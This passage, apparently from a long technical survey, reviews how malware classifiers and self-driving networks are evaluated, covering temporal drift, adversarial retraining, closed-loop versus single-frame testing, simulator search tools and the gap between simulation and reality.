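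Malware comes in families of closely related variants. When files are split at random into training and test sets, most test files have relatives in the training data. But deployed classifiers regularly have to classify files from families that appeared after training. Pei and colleagues split their apps at random, so the accuracies in the table above are probably higher than they would be on later apps.

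Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test. All the training files must be older than the test files. The malicious and benign files must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell old software from new. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The last rule matters because the F1 score depends on how common malware is, even when the classifier stays the same. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of benign apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 correctly and 45 wrongly, which gives an F1 score of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 correctly and 5 wrongly, and the score rises to 0.89.

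Over all four years of the long test, the neural network DeepDrebin did no better than simpler methods, though it did better in the second year. In the original study, which had less data, it had seemed to age better than they did.

Regular updates help, but someone has to label the new apps. Kan and colleagues compared several ways to keep the classifiers current over the 48 months:

| Method | Apps to label | Average F1, Drebin | Average F1, DeepDrebin |
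|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Retrain on the least certain 1% each month | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Retrain on the least certain 25% each month | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Retrain on everything each month | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% would take 25 days in total, and labelling everything would take nearly seven years. The first 1% therefore gives by far the most improvement for the time spent labelling. They also tried setting uncertain apps aside instead of classifying them. This raised the averages to 0.54 and 0.61 without any labels for retraining, but it left about 29,000 and 35,000 apps for someone to check.

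Other files seem to change more slowly. A classifier for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDFs averaged 0.97. But the PDF test covered only ten weeks in 2012, too short a period to show that PDF malware is stable.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, tests classifiers separately on later files and on files that are hard to detect. It contains 3.2 million files of six types, including Android apps and PDFs. The researchers trained a classifier made of decision trees on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. They also kept a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first.

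| Malicious files in the test | Share of the test that is malicious | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the next 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| 75 families absent from the training data | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that every product first missed | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The last column summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of malware in the test. Some of the drop between the rows therefore comes from the lower share of malware. But this can't explain the result for the challenge set, because malware is even rarer in the test of new families and the classifier did much better there. The challenge files also come from the whole period, including the training weeks, so they are harder to recognise for reasons other than age.

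Twelve weeks of ordinary change did little harm, but new malware families and evasive files did more. This kind of test uses files that actually circulated, so there is no doubt that such files can exist, but nobody can run it until they appear. A search like DeepXplore's can look for weaknesses in advance, but it can't show which of them will ever matter.

### What adversarial retraining gains and costs

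If a search finds inputs that fool a classifier, its developers can add them to the training data with the correct label. In adversarial training, they repeat this throughout the training process:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

For each example $x$ with label $y$, the inner search looks for the change $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $L$ of the classifier $h_\theta$. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss on average. The classifier learns to resist only the changes in the permitted set $S$, so the choice of $S$ matters as much in training as in testing.

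Early results from retraining on altered samples were mixed. In the study from which Pei and colleagues took their app designs, a small number of these samples could help, but for some networks adding more made the error rate rise again, to as much as 79%. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared four defences, and all but adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

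Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training a malware classifier on changes to the feature list protects it against changes to real files, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Changing the list took 0.002 seconds per example, while changing a real file took 45 seconds, about 22,000 times as long. But training on examples made by changing the list gave little or no protection against the realistic ones, however many the researchers used. The list examples changed the features in different directions and by much smaller amounts. In a similar experiment on network traffic from hijacked computers, the quickly made examples worked well because their changes resembled the realistic ones.

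Training on feasible changes can work much better. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a machine-learning design from a well-known commercial antivirus product. It uses dynamic features, taken from a report of what a program did when run in an isolated environment. The researchers allowed only changes that a working program could produce. After a few rounds of retraining, the success rate of their attack fell from about 100% to about 0%. This is a strong result against the changes they defined, but they warn that adversarial training can make a classifier more vulnerable to other changes.

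*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found a similar limit in classifiers that adapt to new malware over time. It compared a gradient-based attack with one that uses tree search. A classifier trained to resist the tree-search attack still failed every time against the gradient-based one, and training against the gradient-based attack didn't reliably help against tree search. Researchers who call a classifier "robust" therefore need to name the changes they tested.

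Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary files. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports an experiment with Magika, a model used in a production malware detection system. Magika's accuracy on unaltered files was 99% without adversarial training. It fell to 97% after training against changes of up to 10 bytes and below 90% with 15 bytes. The drop to 97% would add 200,000 errors on ten million files.

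Adversarial training can make a malware classifier less accurate at first, but later gains may partly offset the loss. In *REPLICANT* (2026), two forms of adversarial training lowered the average F1 score in the first month of testing by 5.6 and 3.1 points. But four of the seven classifiers did slightly better over the whole test period, perhaps because the altered samples resembled some later malware.

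### One classifier among several layers

Commercial antivirus products combine classifiers with signatures, which match known malware, and heuristics, which look for suspicious properties. Some also watch what a program does when it runs. If the classifier misses a file, another method may still catch it.

DeepXplore searches for inputs that change one network's answer while the other two keep theirs. A product that ran all three app networks and took a majority vote would therefore usually still give the original answer on these inputs, even though the test counts an error for one network.

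Adding layers of detection helps little when they all miss the same files, just as adding similar steering networks does. The challenge files in *EMBER2024* show that this happens often. If 70 products each missed half of all malware independently, a file would get past all of them about once in 10²¹ tries, but Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 such files in 64 weeks. New malware can get past many products at once because none of them has seen anything like it.

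More layers can also mean more false alarms. If each of two layers wrongly blocks 1% of benign files and either can block a file alone, together they may block almost 2%. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. A developer may therefore set the classifier to flag only the clearest cases and leave the doubtful ones to other layers, which makes the classifier look worse when tested alone.

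To find out how a classifier's failure affects users, a defender has to run the whole product on the files the classifier missed and count how many still get through. The defender should do the same with benign files, using customers' settings. DeepXplore's feature lists can't be used for this, because signatures need a file to match and behaviour monitoring needs a program to run.

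## From a wrong prediction to unsafe driving: single-frame and closed-loop tests

Testing a steering network alone doesn't show how the car would behave, just as testing a malware classifier alone doesn't show which files would get past the whole product. DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad use single-frame tests, which score a network's output on recorded or altered images without letting it drive. In a closed-loop test, the network controls a car, nearly always a simulated one. Each steering command moves the car, which changes the next camera image and so the next command. Researchers also call single-frame tests offline tests and closed-loop tests online tests.

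### How far a steering error moves a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road, and its camera takes 30 frames a second. The network turns the front wheels 0.5° too far to the left. For small angles, the car's sideways drift after $t$ seconds is about

$$d = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{2L}\,t^2$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ is the steering error and $L$ is the distance between the axles, here 2.8 metres.

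If the error lasts for one frame, the car moves 0.7 millimetres sideways. It also points 0.12° to the left afterwards, so it keeps drifting once the wheels have straightened and is 8 centimetres off course after two seconds. If the error lasts for the full two seconds, the car drifts 2.5 metres, which puts nearly all of it in the next lane.

| Steering error | Average error over 60 frames | Drift after two seconds |
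|---|---|---|
| 0.5° left on one frame | 0.008° | 8 cm |
| 5° left on one frame | 0.08° | 82 cm |
| 0.5°, alternating left and right | 0.5° | 4 cm |
| 0.5° left on every frame | 0.5° | 2.5 m |

The last two rows have the same average error, but their drift differs by a factor of 60. A score that ignores the direction of the errors is the same for both.

A large error on one frame can be harmless. The table assumes that the network never reacts to the drift, but in practice it gets a new image every thirtieth of a second. After the single 5° error, the car points 1.2° to the left, and a network that has learned to recover will steer back long before the car has drifted 82 centimetres. The steering motor also needs time to turn the wheels, so the car may barely have begun to turn when the next command arrives.

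Feedback can also limit the effect of a constant bias. If the network steers back by 0.5° for every 20 centimetres the car is off-centre, a bias of 0.5° makes the car settle 20 centimetres to one side. But a network trained without shifted camera views, which DAVE-2 used, may correct too weakly, and its errors may grow as the car drifts. A test on frames recorded while a human driver kept the car well centred does not measure how strongly the network corrects or whether its errors grow.

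### When offline and online tests disagree

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two networks from the Udacity contest, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 simulated scenarios. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), they added a third network, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios. They described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road shape, weather and car speed. The 90 scenarios included every pair of attribute values.

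For the offline test, the simulator generated a drive along the road and labelled each image with the steering angle that the road required. The network predicted an angle for every image, and the researchers averaged the size of its errors. For the online test, the network steered the car, and the researchers recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. A network failed the offline test if its average error was 2.5° or more, and the online test if the car strayed more than about a metre from the lane centre.

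The researchers chose 2.5° to match that metre. At 30 km/h, a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, their figure for a driver's reaction time. Travelling that far at 2.5° to the lane moves it 0.98 metres sideways. This calculation treats a steering error as a fixed error in the direction of travel, but turned wheels keep changing that direction. By the formula above, front wheels that are 2.5° off would move the car about 3.9 metres sideways. An error of 2.5° at the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels perhaps a fifteenth as far, would move it only 26 centimetres. The researchers couldn't confirm the unit of the Udacity angles, so the match is rough. They report that halving the offline limit changes the counts but not the conclusion.

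The 2021 study gave these results:

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and online tests gave different results in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In the 2019 study, the figures were 44% for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In nearly all of these cases, the model passed offline but failed online. Of the 224 online runs in which the car strayed too far, 150 had passed offline. In one example, the error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate.

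The researchers claim in their abstract that large offline errors "always led to severe safety violations", but their table has two exceptions. Both were close to the limits, and the researchers suspect that the road ended before the car could drift further.

The claim is also less impressive than it sounds because the networks failed online in 83% of all runs. Random offline alarms would have been right 83% of the time, while the actual alarms were right 97% of the time (74 of 76). The high failure rate isn't surprising, because the networks were trained on sunny road footage and tested in simulated snow, rain and fog. With better networks, offline alarms might be wrong more often.

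This experiment's offline score averages the error over a whole drive, so a 25° error on one frame in 600 raises it by only 0.04°. The results show that a small average error doesn't guarantee safe driving, but they don't show whether one large error, like those DeepXplore finds, would cause a crash.

An online run took up to 20 or 30 minutes, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the offline test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and used a rule-learning algorithm to predict from a scenario's attributes whether the two tests would agree. The most reliable rule for agreement applied to Chauffeur on one kind of straight road, and it was right only 71% of the time. On curved roads, Autumn's two results disagreed 95% of the time. They concluded that offline results can't be used to skip online tests.

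*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) calls offline tests model-level and closed-loop tests system-level. It compares model-level tests to the unit tests that programmers run on one piece of a program. A model-level test can expose a badly trained network, but nobody can work out from many small prediction errors whether the car will leave the road. The figures above support using offline tests as an easy first check. A network with a large average error probably needs more training, but one that passes still needs closed-loop testing.

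### Searching a simulator for dangerous situations

Experts can write the scenarios for closed-loop tests, or testers can extract them from recorded driving, but most of these will be easy for a decent driving system. A search algorithm can look for hard ones, and might vary the bends in the road, the weather, or the positions and speeds of other vehicles. After each run it scores how close the car came to failing, for example by its smallest distance to another vehicle or to the edge of the lane, and tries to make that distance smaller.

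The kind of gradient DeepXplore uses is rarely available in closed-loop tests. The tester would need to know how the smallest distance changes with, say, another car's starting speed. That effect passes through hundreds of frames, the image-rendering software, the physics engine and the planner's code, and most simulators don't calculate derivatives through all of this. The outcome can also change abruptly, for example when a slightly slower car ahead makes the planner overtake instead of waiting, and a gradient can't guide the search at such a point.

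An evolutionary search needs only the final score of each run. For example, suppose the search varies the gap and speed at which another car cuts in front of the one under test. In three runs, the cars come within 9, 6 and 4 metres of each other. The search keeps the 4-metre run, makes copies with slightly different gaps and speeds, and gets 5, 3 and 1.5 metres. It then continues from the 1.5-metre run. A score that recorded only crashes would be zero for all six runs, so the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

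Another option is reinforcement learning, in which a program controls another vehicle or a pedestrian and is rewarded for causing a collision. The program chooses its actions moment by moment, so it can respond to the car under test, whereas a simple evolutionary search fixes the other vehicle's behaviour in advance. But the program may need many runs to learn, and it may learn just to ram the car unless the reward penalises reckless behaviour. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, cite two research groups that have used reinforcement learning to find collisions.

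Search is slow even without computing gradients. Naziri and Stocco note that AV-Fuzzer, which uses a genetic algorithm, found about one failure per 20 simulations. DriveFuzz, a fuzzer guided by the car's physical state and by traffic rules, found about one failure every 19 minutes.

### SafePlanner

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied evolutionary search to the planner in Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. On every frame, the planner sorts the situation into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights, and each scene has its own rules. The researchers read the code and found 80 possible transitions between scenes (counting staying in the same one). They tested 30 and left out the rest, mainly because the simulator's map lacked the necessary information.

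They combined these transitions with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, such as cutting in while braking. This gave 712 starting scenarios. The search then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed. Its score combined three averages: the distance between the vehicles, the car's distance from the centre of its target lane, and the angle between the car and the lane.

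Because the search uses average distance, it may overlook some brief near misses. If another car stays 30 metres away for 19 seconds and comes within a metre for one second, the average distance is still more than 28 metres. An average steering error can similarly fail to reveal a large error in a single frame.

SafePlanner ran 20,635 tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, or one in about 40 tests. The researchers sorted these by hand into 156 groups and then into 15 underlying causes, so the raw count exaggerates the number of separate faults, as DeepXplore's does. Only four of the causes could lead to collisions. They account for 113 of the 520 behaviours, but two of them also include cases where the car only got stuck, so the number of collisions is between 22 and 113. In the other behaviours, the car stood still for too long, missed its destination, or failed to make an emergency stop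 or pull over. The 54 failed emergency stops could be dangerous, but waiting too long behind a parked car is usually only an inconvenience.

In a separate comparison, SafePlanner and three simpler versions each ran for nine hours. The full tool found ten distinct faults. The two versions that used only the planned scenarios or only the evolutionary search found seven each, and the version that used neither found four. The researchers report a single result for each version, so luck may explain part of the difference.

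Code coverage is more informative for Apollo's planner than for a neural network, because the planner is ordinary code with branches. The tests executed 84% of the functions and 63% of the decisions in the parts that the researchers measured. The researchers also found that one stage of a right turn never ran, which the list of failures alone would not have revealed. Apollo skips that stage above a certain speed, and the car was always going faster than that.

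### Starting from near misses

Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, starts from complete simulations that ended without a crash. It uses the recorded positions, speeds and turning rates to find moments when another vehicle or a pedestrian crossed the car's path or nearly did. It cuts out a clip of six or ten seconds around each risky moment, gives the nearest road user a different model of vehicle or a different steering angle, and runs the clip again. Because the clips are short, little simulation time goes to the uneventful parts of a drive.

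The researchers tested InterFuser and TransFuser, two driving systems that combine cameras with laser scanners, in the open-source simulator CARLA. They compared Foresee with random clips and with clips chosen by SelfOracle, which detects unfamiliar camera images. They ran 34,416 simulations in all. The table shows results for the setting that revealed the most collisions, which used ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per route. The figures are rounded averages of three repetitions, each with about 1,800 clips per method.

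| How the clips were chosen | InterFuser collisions | TransFuser collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 | 53 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 | 88 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 | 122 |

Foresee clearly helped with InterFuser, but with TransFuser it did only very slightly better than random clips. For InterFuser, the researchers also tried a clip around every second of every drive, which took 43 days of computing and found 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many, but it found about 15 an hour instead of 3.5.

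Naziri and Stocco found it difficult to predict crashes without running the clips. They trained classifiers on the time to collision, distance and relative speed in the most critical encounters. Depending on the scenario, only 12% to 41% of the encounters the classifiers flagged led to a crash when the researchers altered them. A near miss is a reason to run another simulation, but weak evidence of a fault by itself.

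The paper describes its changes to the traffic as small, but the new steering angle is a random value from the full range that the simulator accepts. A neighbouring car can therefore swerve hard into the one under test. About three quarters of Foresee's collisions in the table were side-on with other vehicles, and some of these may have been unavoidable.

### How tracking and planning change an error

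In a modular car, a perception error has to get through tracking and planning before it affects the wheels or the brakes. A tracker links detections on successive frames into one moving object and keeps that object for a while if the detector misses it. Suppose the tracker drops a car after five missed frames in a row, and the detector misses the car on 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five frames in any given run of five is one in 100,000. But if fog hides the car on five frames in a row, the tracker drops it within a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second.

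Tracking can also make a small error worse. If a detector places a parked car half a metre too far forward in one frame, the car appears to have moved half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, which is 15 metres per second. If the tracker passed on this speed without smoothing it, the planner might brake or swerve for a car that isn't moving. Averaging over several frames reduces the false speed, but it also delays the response when a moving car brakes.

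SafePlanner reports a crash that Apollo's planner could have avoided despite a perception error. Apollo didn't reliably detect a stopped car until it was about 20 metres away. This was late, but Apollo's car needed only 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 6 m/s², and steady braking at a third of that rate would have stopped it in time. However, Apollo's path optimisation favours a comfortable ride and prevented the car from braking hard enough. Testing the detector alone would have revealed only the late detection, while the closed-loop test also revealed the planner's fault.

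Naziri and Stocco found amplification in Apollo 8. When another vehicle moved into Apollo's lane, the planner chose a sharp path around it. The controller overcorrected while following that path, and the car swung from side to side until it left the lane and hit a wall, a pole or a bench. Perception also contributed, because it didn't consistently detect these objects in advance. In 144 clips, Apollo hit objects beside the road 21 times and other vehicles four times, and it got stuck five times. The paper counts all 30 as collisions. Apollo usually avoided the other vehicle, so a test that ended once that danger had passed would have recorded a success.

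In heavy simulated weather, InterFuser and TransFuser drove more slowly, and Naziri and Stocco recorded no head-on collisions and no collisions with roadside objects. The systems still had 34 side-on collisions and hit pedestrians eight times, and the researchers attribute some of the four rear-end collisions to the slow driving. Slowing down is sensible in poor visibility, but it doesn't make up for failing to detect a pedestrian.

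### Which failures are real

The same simulation can end differently when a tester repeats it. One likely cause is timing. If an image reaches the network slightly later, the steering command also comes later, and in a closed loop that delay can change the car's path. Naziri and Stocco therefore repeated every experiment three times, and they acknowledge that so few repetitions may limit how robust their results are. Their averages don't show how many crashes recurred. An average of 94 collisions could mean the same 94 crashes in every run or 282 different crashes that each happened once.

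Unstable results matter most when engineers check a repair. If a scenario ends in a crash on one run in three, a patch that does nothing will still pass three runs without a crash 30% of the time. It takes eight clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Unstable results can also mislead an evolutionary search, because it keeps the runs with the most dangerous scores, some of which are flukes. Testers should rerun a failing scenario several times before they report the failure, and give the share of runs in which it happened.

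A repeatable crash isn't necessarily the driving system's fault. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about ten metres to stop, so braking can't prevent a collision with a stationary object that first becomes visible eight metres ahead. SafePlanner starts every test with safe distances and speeds to exclude unavoidable crashes. Foresee checks that a replacement vehicle fits into the gap between its neighbours and doesn't cause an immediate crash. Neither check rules out a later manoeuvre that no driver could have handled. A tester could rerun each crash with perfect perception and the hardest possible braking or steering, and set the case aside if the car still crashes.

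Other failures come from the simulator. In CARLA, some map sensors are invisible objects that vehicles can hit if they appear in the wrong place. Naziri and Stocco avoided these collisions by placing each vehicle slightly above the road and letting it drop. They also found that a clip could be invalid if it ended at a point that CARLA doesn't accept as part of a route. Repeating a test in a second simulator can also help find artefacts, as *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did with a search-based test of a pedestrian-detection system.

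The best evidence that a failure comes from a fault in the driving system is a repair that stops the failure. Kim, Han and colleagues used Apollo's internal messages to trace each failure to a part of the planner. They patched four of the 15 causes, and those four accounted for 186 of the 520 hazardous behaviours. Those failures disappeared, and they saw no side effects. They did not patch the other 11 because the repairs would have required new features or changes that might cause failures elsewhere.

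A successful patch can still leave doubt about the source of a problem. One of the four causes made the car stop instead of changing lanes. Apollo allows a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes are at most 3.8 metres apart, which is the 3.5-metre lane width in its map plus a 30-centimetre margin. In the simulation they were 3.88 metres apart. Apollo should have warned the driver that it couldn't change lanes, and the researchers treat the missing warning as a separate safety problem. But Apollo's map was converted from the simulator's, so the extra eight centimetres may have come from the conversion, and a car with a more accurate map might have changed lanes without any patch.

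## From simulation to the physical road

The eight extra centimetres between Apollo's lanes are a small example of the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways the gap can mislead testers. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, and false confidence arises when a simulation misses a failure that does. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence is more dangerous because nobody looks for the fault.

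### Where the gap comes from

Simulated camera images are usually cleaner than real ones, with less noise, fewer reflections and less background clutter. A network may therefore drive well in simulation and fail on a real road. A network trained on real photographs can likewise fail on a simulated road whose asphalt looks unrealistic. Some simulators skip the images and give the planner the exact position of every object, so tests in them cannot reveal perception errors.

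The simulated car may also respond to its controls differently from the real one. Suppose the simulated car can brake at 8 m/s², but the real one manages only 5 m/s² on a wet road. From 20 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 25 metres and the real one needs 40. A test with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead would pass in simulation and fail on the road. If the simulated brakes were weaker than the real ones, the tests would produce false alarms instead.

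A real car also needs time to read the camera, run the network and move the steering motor. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres during a delay of a tenth of a second, and late corrections can make it swing from side to side. Some simulators pause the simulated world while the network calculates, which removes part of the delay and can hide the swinging. A simulator on an overloaded computer can add delays that the real car doesn't have.

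Other road users react to the car, and their reactions are hard to simulate. A scripted pedestrian who steps out and never looks up can cause collisions that a real pedestrian would prevent by stopping. If simulated drivers always keep to their lanes, testing misses failures that start with another driver's mistake.

Some of these errors can cancel out in one test but not in another, so a simulator that matches reality in the first can be quite inaccurate in the second. For example, a real car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 44 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A simulated car that reacts in 0.95 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² also needs 44 metres. From 10 m/s, though, the real car needs 12 metres and the simulated one nearly 16.

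### A model car and its digital copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared a 1/16-scale car with a simulated copy. Both drove at up to 5 km/h on the same 11-metre indoor track, with no traffic. The researchers matched the simulated camera to the real one and used a photograph of the track as the simulated road surface.

The researchers tested three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, and measured the steering angle, the car's position across the track, and the network's uncertainty. The physical car could not measure its own position, so they trained another network to estimate it from the camera image, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide.

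On ordinary laps, no car left the track in simulation or on the physical track. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, but the distributions of positions differed, so a car can take a different path even when its steering outputs match overall. The physical car made sharper turns and corrected its course more often, perhaps because real images are noisier and real steering takes time to respond.

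The researchers then disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. Over the three networks, this gave 285 laps in each world:

| Result of the lap | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| Left the track and recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track and didn't recover | 152 | 191 |

The number of failures was almost the same, 197 against 206, but the physical car's failures were more severe. It got back onto the track after only 7% of them, compared with 23% for the simulated car. Results for changes to brightness, contrast and colour transferred poorly from simulation to the physical car. With these changes, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the track, and the physical car completed only seven.

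The researchers also added adversarial patterns to the camera images, either for the whole lap or only near bends, to push the car to one side. This time the patterns caused failures on more simulated laps (32 of 36) than physical ones (22 of 36). Chauffeur failed on eight of its 12 simulated laps and on none of its physical laps. The researchers attribute this to noise in the real images, which disrupts the pattern, whereas simulated images are clean and predictable.

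The researchers trained a separate copy of each network for each world, on laps they drove by hand there, so the simulated and physical cars never ran the same weights. Some of the differences may therefore come from training rather than the simulator. The experiment can't fully show whether one particular network will behave the same way in both worlds, which is what an engineer usually wants to know.

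### The same driving software at four levels of realism

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) kept the driving software the same and changed how much of its surroundings was real. They also used a small car, with two driving systems. One was a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images, and the other was a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

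The researchers tried two kinds of test that combine simulation with real driving. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moves across the floor while its software receives simulated images. Tracking cameras in the room send the car's position to the simulator, which draws the matching view. In a mixed-reality test, the software receives real sensor data with simulated obstacles added.

The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches. The hard course had one on a bend and another immediately after it. A third course was in a larger, more cluttered room where DAVE-2 had never driven. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

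| Driving system and course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DAVE-2, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

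Simulation produced false alarms for DAVE-2 on the hard course and false confidence in the new room, so a tester couldn't correct for both errors by always being more cautious or always being less cautious. The simulated images of the hard course were too unlike the real images the network had trained on. In the new room, the simulator probably left out whatever confused the network.

To trace the modular system's failures, the researchers gave the planner the exact obstacle positions. It then completed all eight runs in both simulation and the real world, so the real-world failures had come from perception. The simulated sensor data had been too clean to reveal them.

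The simulator's steering was also inaccurate. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was 0.98 metres in both directions. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes this error because it uses the real car, but DAVE-2 still failed every run on the hard course, so the images mattered more than the mechanics there.

Mixed reality matched the real results best, partly because most of each image comes from the real camera and the simulator supplies only the obstacles. The method avoids collisions but saves little driving time, since it still requires a real car and track.

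The study also had very few runs. If the modular system were equally likely to fail in both worlds, all four failures would happen in the real world about 4% of the time. Even if mixed reality perfectly reproduced a true failure rate of 50%, it would give exactly four failures in eight runs only 27% of the time, so the exact match is partly luck. The study also leaves out parts of the gap between simulation and reality. The tracking cameras located the car to within about half a millimetre, and all four set-ups ran the driving software on the same workstation, which kept the delays similar.

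### What researchers measure, and what neural rendering adds

The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the reality gap published since 2018. About three quarters try to reduce the gap, most often by making sensor data, scenarios or traffic more realistic. Only 61 report measures from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only sensor data can show that its images resemble real ones, but not that the same tests would fail on a road. The survey covers peer-reviewed research, so it's weak evidence about what car makers do in private.

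Neural rendering is a popular way to get more realistic images. Engineers drive a camera along a street and train a model to reproduce the recorded images from the known camera positions. The model can then draw the street from new positions nearby. This lets a simulated car steer along a street with its real layout, textures and light, without anyone building the scene by hand. NVIDIA's early simulator for DAVE-2 did something similar by shifting recorded video frames, but warping a flat image works only for small movements.

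Neural rendering is most reliable near the recorded path. If the camera car stayed in its lane and the car under test drifts two metres to the left, the model must generate surfaces the camera never recorded. The images therefore get worse just as a failure begins. A smeared kerb could cause the car to leave the road, or make a bad network look no worse than a good one.

Moving objects are also a problem, because other drivers can't react if the tester simply replays the recorded traffic. If the test car brakes earlier than the camera car did, a vehicle may hit it from behind when the real driver would have slowed down. Shadows and weather also stay as recorded unless another model changes them.

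Lambertenghi and colleagues classify generated images as synthetic even when the model that produced them learned from real recordings. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco point out that better images do not improve the simulated brakes and steering. They add that image-generating methods can introduce false details and slow the simulation.

### Whether a network uses the same evidence

A network can steer correctly on a realistic simulated image while relying on the wrong part of it. Suppose a network steers by the lane markings in a real photograph but by an odd patch of sky in the simulated copy. If a tester covers the simulated markings with fog, the steering doesn't change and the test passes, even though the same fog on a real road could send the car out of its lane.

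Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, propose a check for this problem. They call it mechanism parity when a network uses the same evidence in a real image and its simulated copy. To find the evidence, they follow the input gradient, as DeepXplore does, until a small change to the image has shifted the output by a set amount. The parts that had to change most are the ones that mattered. They average the changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compare the two grids:

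$$D = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\left(M^{real}_p - M^{sim}_p\right)^2$$

Here $M_p$ is the average change in cell $p$. A low $D$ means that the network relied on similar parts of both pictures.

Suppose the grid has four cells and the real image gives (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2), with all the evidence in the lower half, where the road is. If the simulated image gives (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), the evidence has moved to the sky and $D$ is 0.04. If it gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), the evidence is in the same place but half as strong, and $D$ is 0.005. $D$ therefore depends on both the location and the strength of the evidence, and a single value can't separate the two.

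The researchers compared 96 real street photographs with copies made by ten image generators, using one steering network and two networks that mark drivable areas and lane lines. Output agreement was only weakly correlated with $D$, at +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable areas and −0.09 for lane lines. On two further scenes, all three correlations were close to zero. They would be strongly negative if matching outputs meant matching evidence.

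A measure that was mostly noise would also give correlations near zero, so the researchers ran a control experiment. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the picture. A second copy had to keep using the road. On 60 test frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. Even so, $D$ was about twice as high for the copy that read the patch.

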